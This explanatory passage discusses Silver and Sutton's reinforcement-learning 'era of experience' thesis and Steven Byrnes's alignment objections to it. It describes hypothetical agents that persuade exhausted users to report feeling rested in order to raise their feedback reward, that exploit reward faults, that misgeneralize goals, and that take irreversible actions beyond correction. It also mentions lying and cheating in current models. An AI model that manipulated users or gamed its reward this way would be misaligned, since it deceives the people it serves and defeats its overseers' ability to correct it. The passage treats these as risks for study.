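The most capable systems now combine human text with reinforcement learning. Patel sees pretraining as a useful starting point that lets reinforcement learning work on olympiad problems and whole computer programs. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing rather than animals that grow up through experience, and considers improving them a legitimate approach. Some DeepMind researchers and many at Anthropic and OpenAI also expect language models to become much more capable, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

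According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton replies that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. This is a reasonable criticism of a model that only imitates text. But a verifier can provide the evaluation, and developers already use verifiers to train language models in mathematics and programming.

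The evidence so far best supports a moderate version of the thesis, in which models are pretrained on human text and then gain a growing share of their ability from experience. Ineffable plans to skip human text. That approach has worked in games and a few other narrow domains, but nobody has shown that it can produce a generally capable system.

### Goals that differ from the intended ones

Some alignment researchers accept much of the forecast but think the system it describes would be dangerous. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will be reinforcement learning agents that have more in common with MuZero than with language models. He strongly disagrees that Silver and Sutton know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

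The adjustable reward has a weakness, because the user's feedback is the highest goal. In the fitness example, an agent could improve the feedback by helping the user feel rested, or by persuading an exhausted user to report feeling rested. Training may favour persuasion if it is easier.

Silver and Sutton reply that people can often correct a bad reward gradually. In the standard example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, they suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this cannot guarantee perfect alignment. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods, and that systems which reason less like humans may be harder to interpret. They expect the time taken by real experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI can improve itself,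 but this limit would be much weaker for an agent that learned mostly in a fast simulation.

In the comments on his essay, Byrnes expects developers to fix flagrant lying and cheating in current models through ordinary debugging. He also thinks that situations will rarely stay unfamiliar for long to an agent that keeps learning, because each one becomes part of its experience, with exceptions for irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. Irreversible actions are a serious problem for Silver and Sutton's reply, since nobody can correct a reward by trial and error if the first error is permanent. Another commenter expects developers' fixes to work in every case they test and then fail in a more extreme one.

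In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that future agents will exploit faults in their rewards more seriously than language models do, because programmers will write those rewards in code instead of ordinary language. His argument applies less directly to Silver and Sutton's proposal, where a neural network could interpret a request in plain English, but an agent can exploit a network's mistakes too. Byrnes also warns of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. For example, if the coin in a game is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent may learn to go right rather than to collect the coin.

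Byrnes wants researchers to find out how human social instincts work and build something similar into an agent's reward. He says this may be the "least-bad plausible plan." One commenter objects that a mistake in those instincts could become permanent, whereas later generations have so far been able to repair the mistakes of earlier ones. Byrnes agrees that the plan could have a single irreversible point of failure but doubts that any approach can avoid one.
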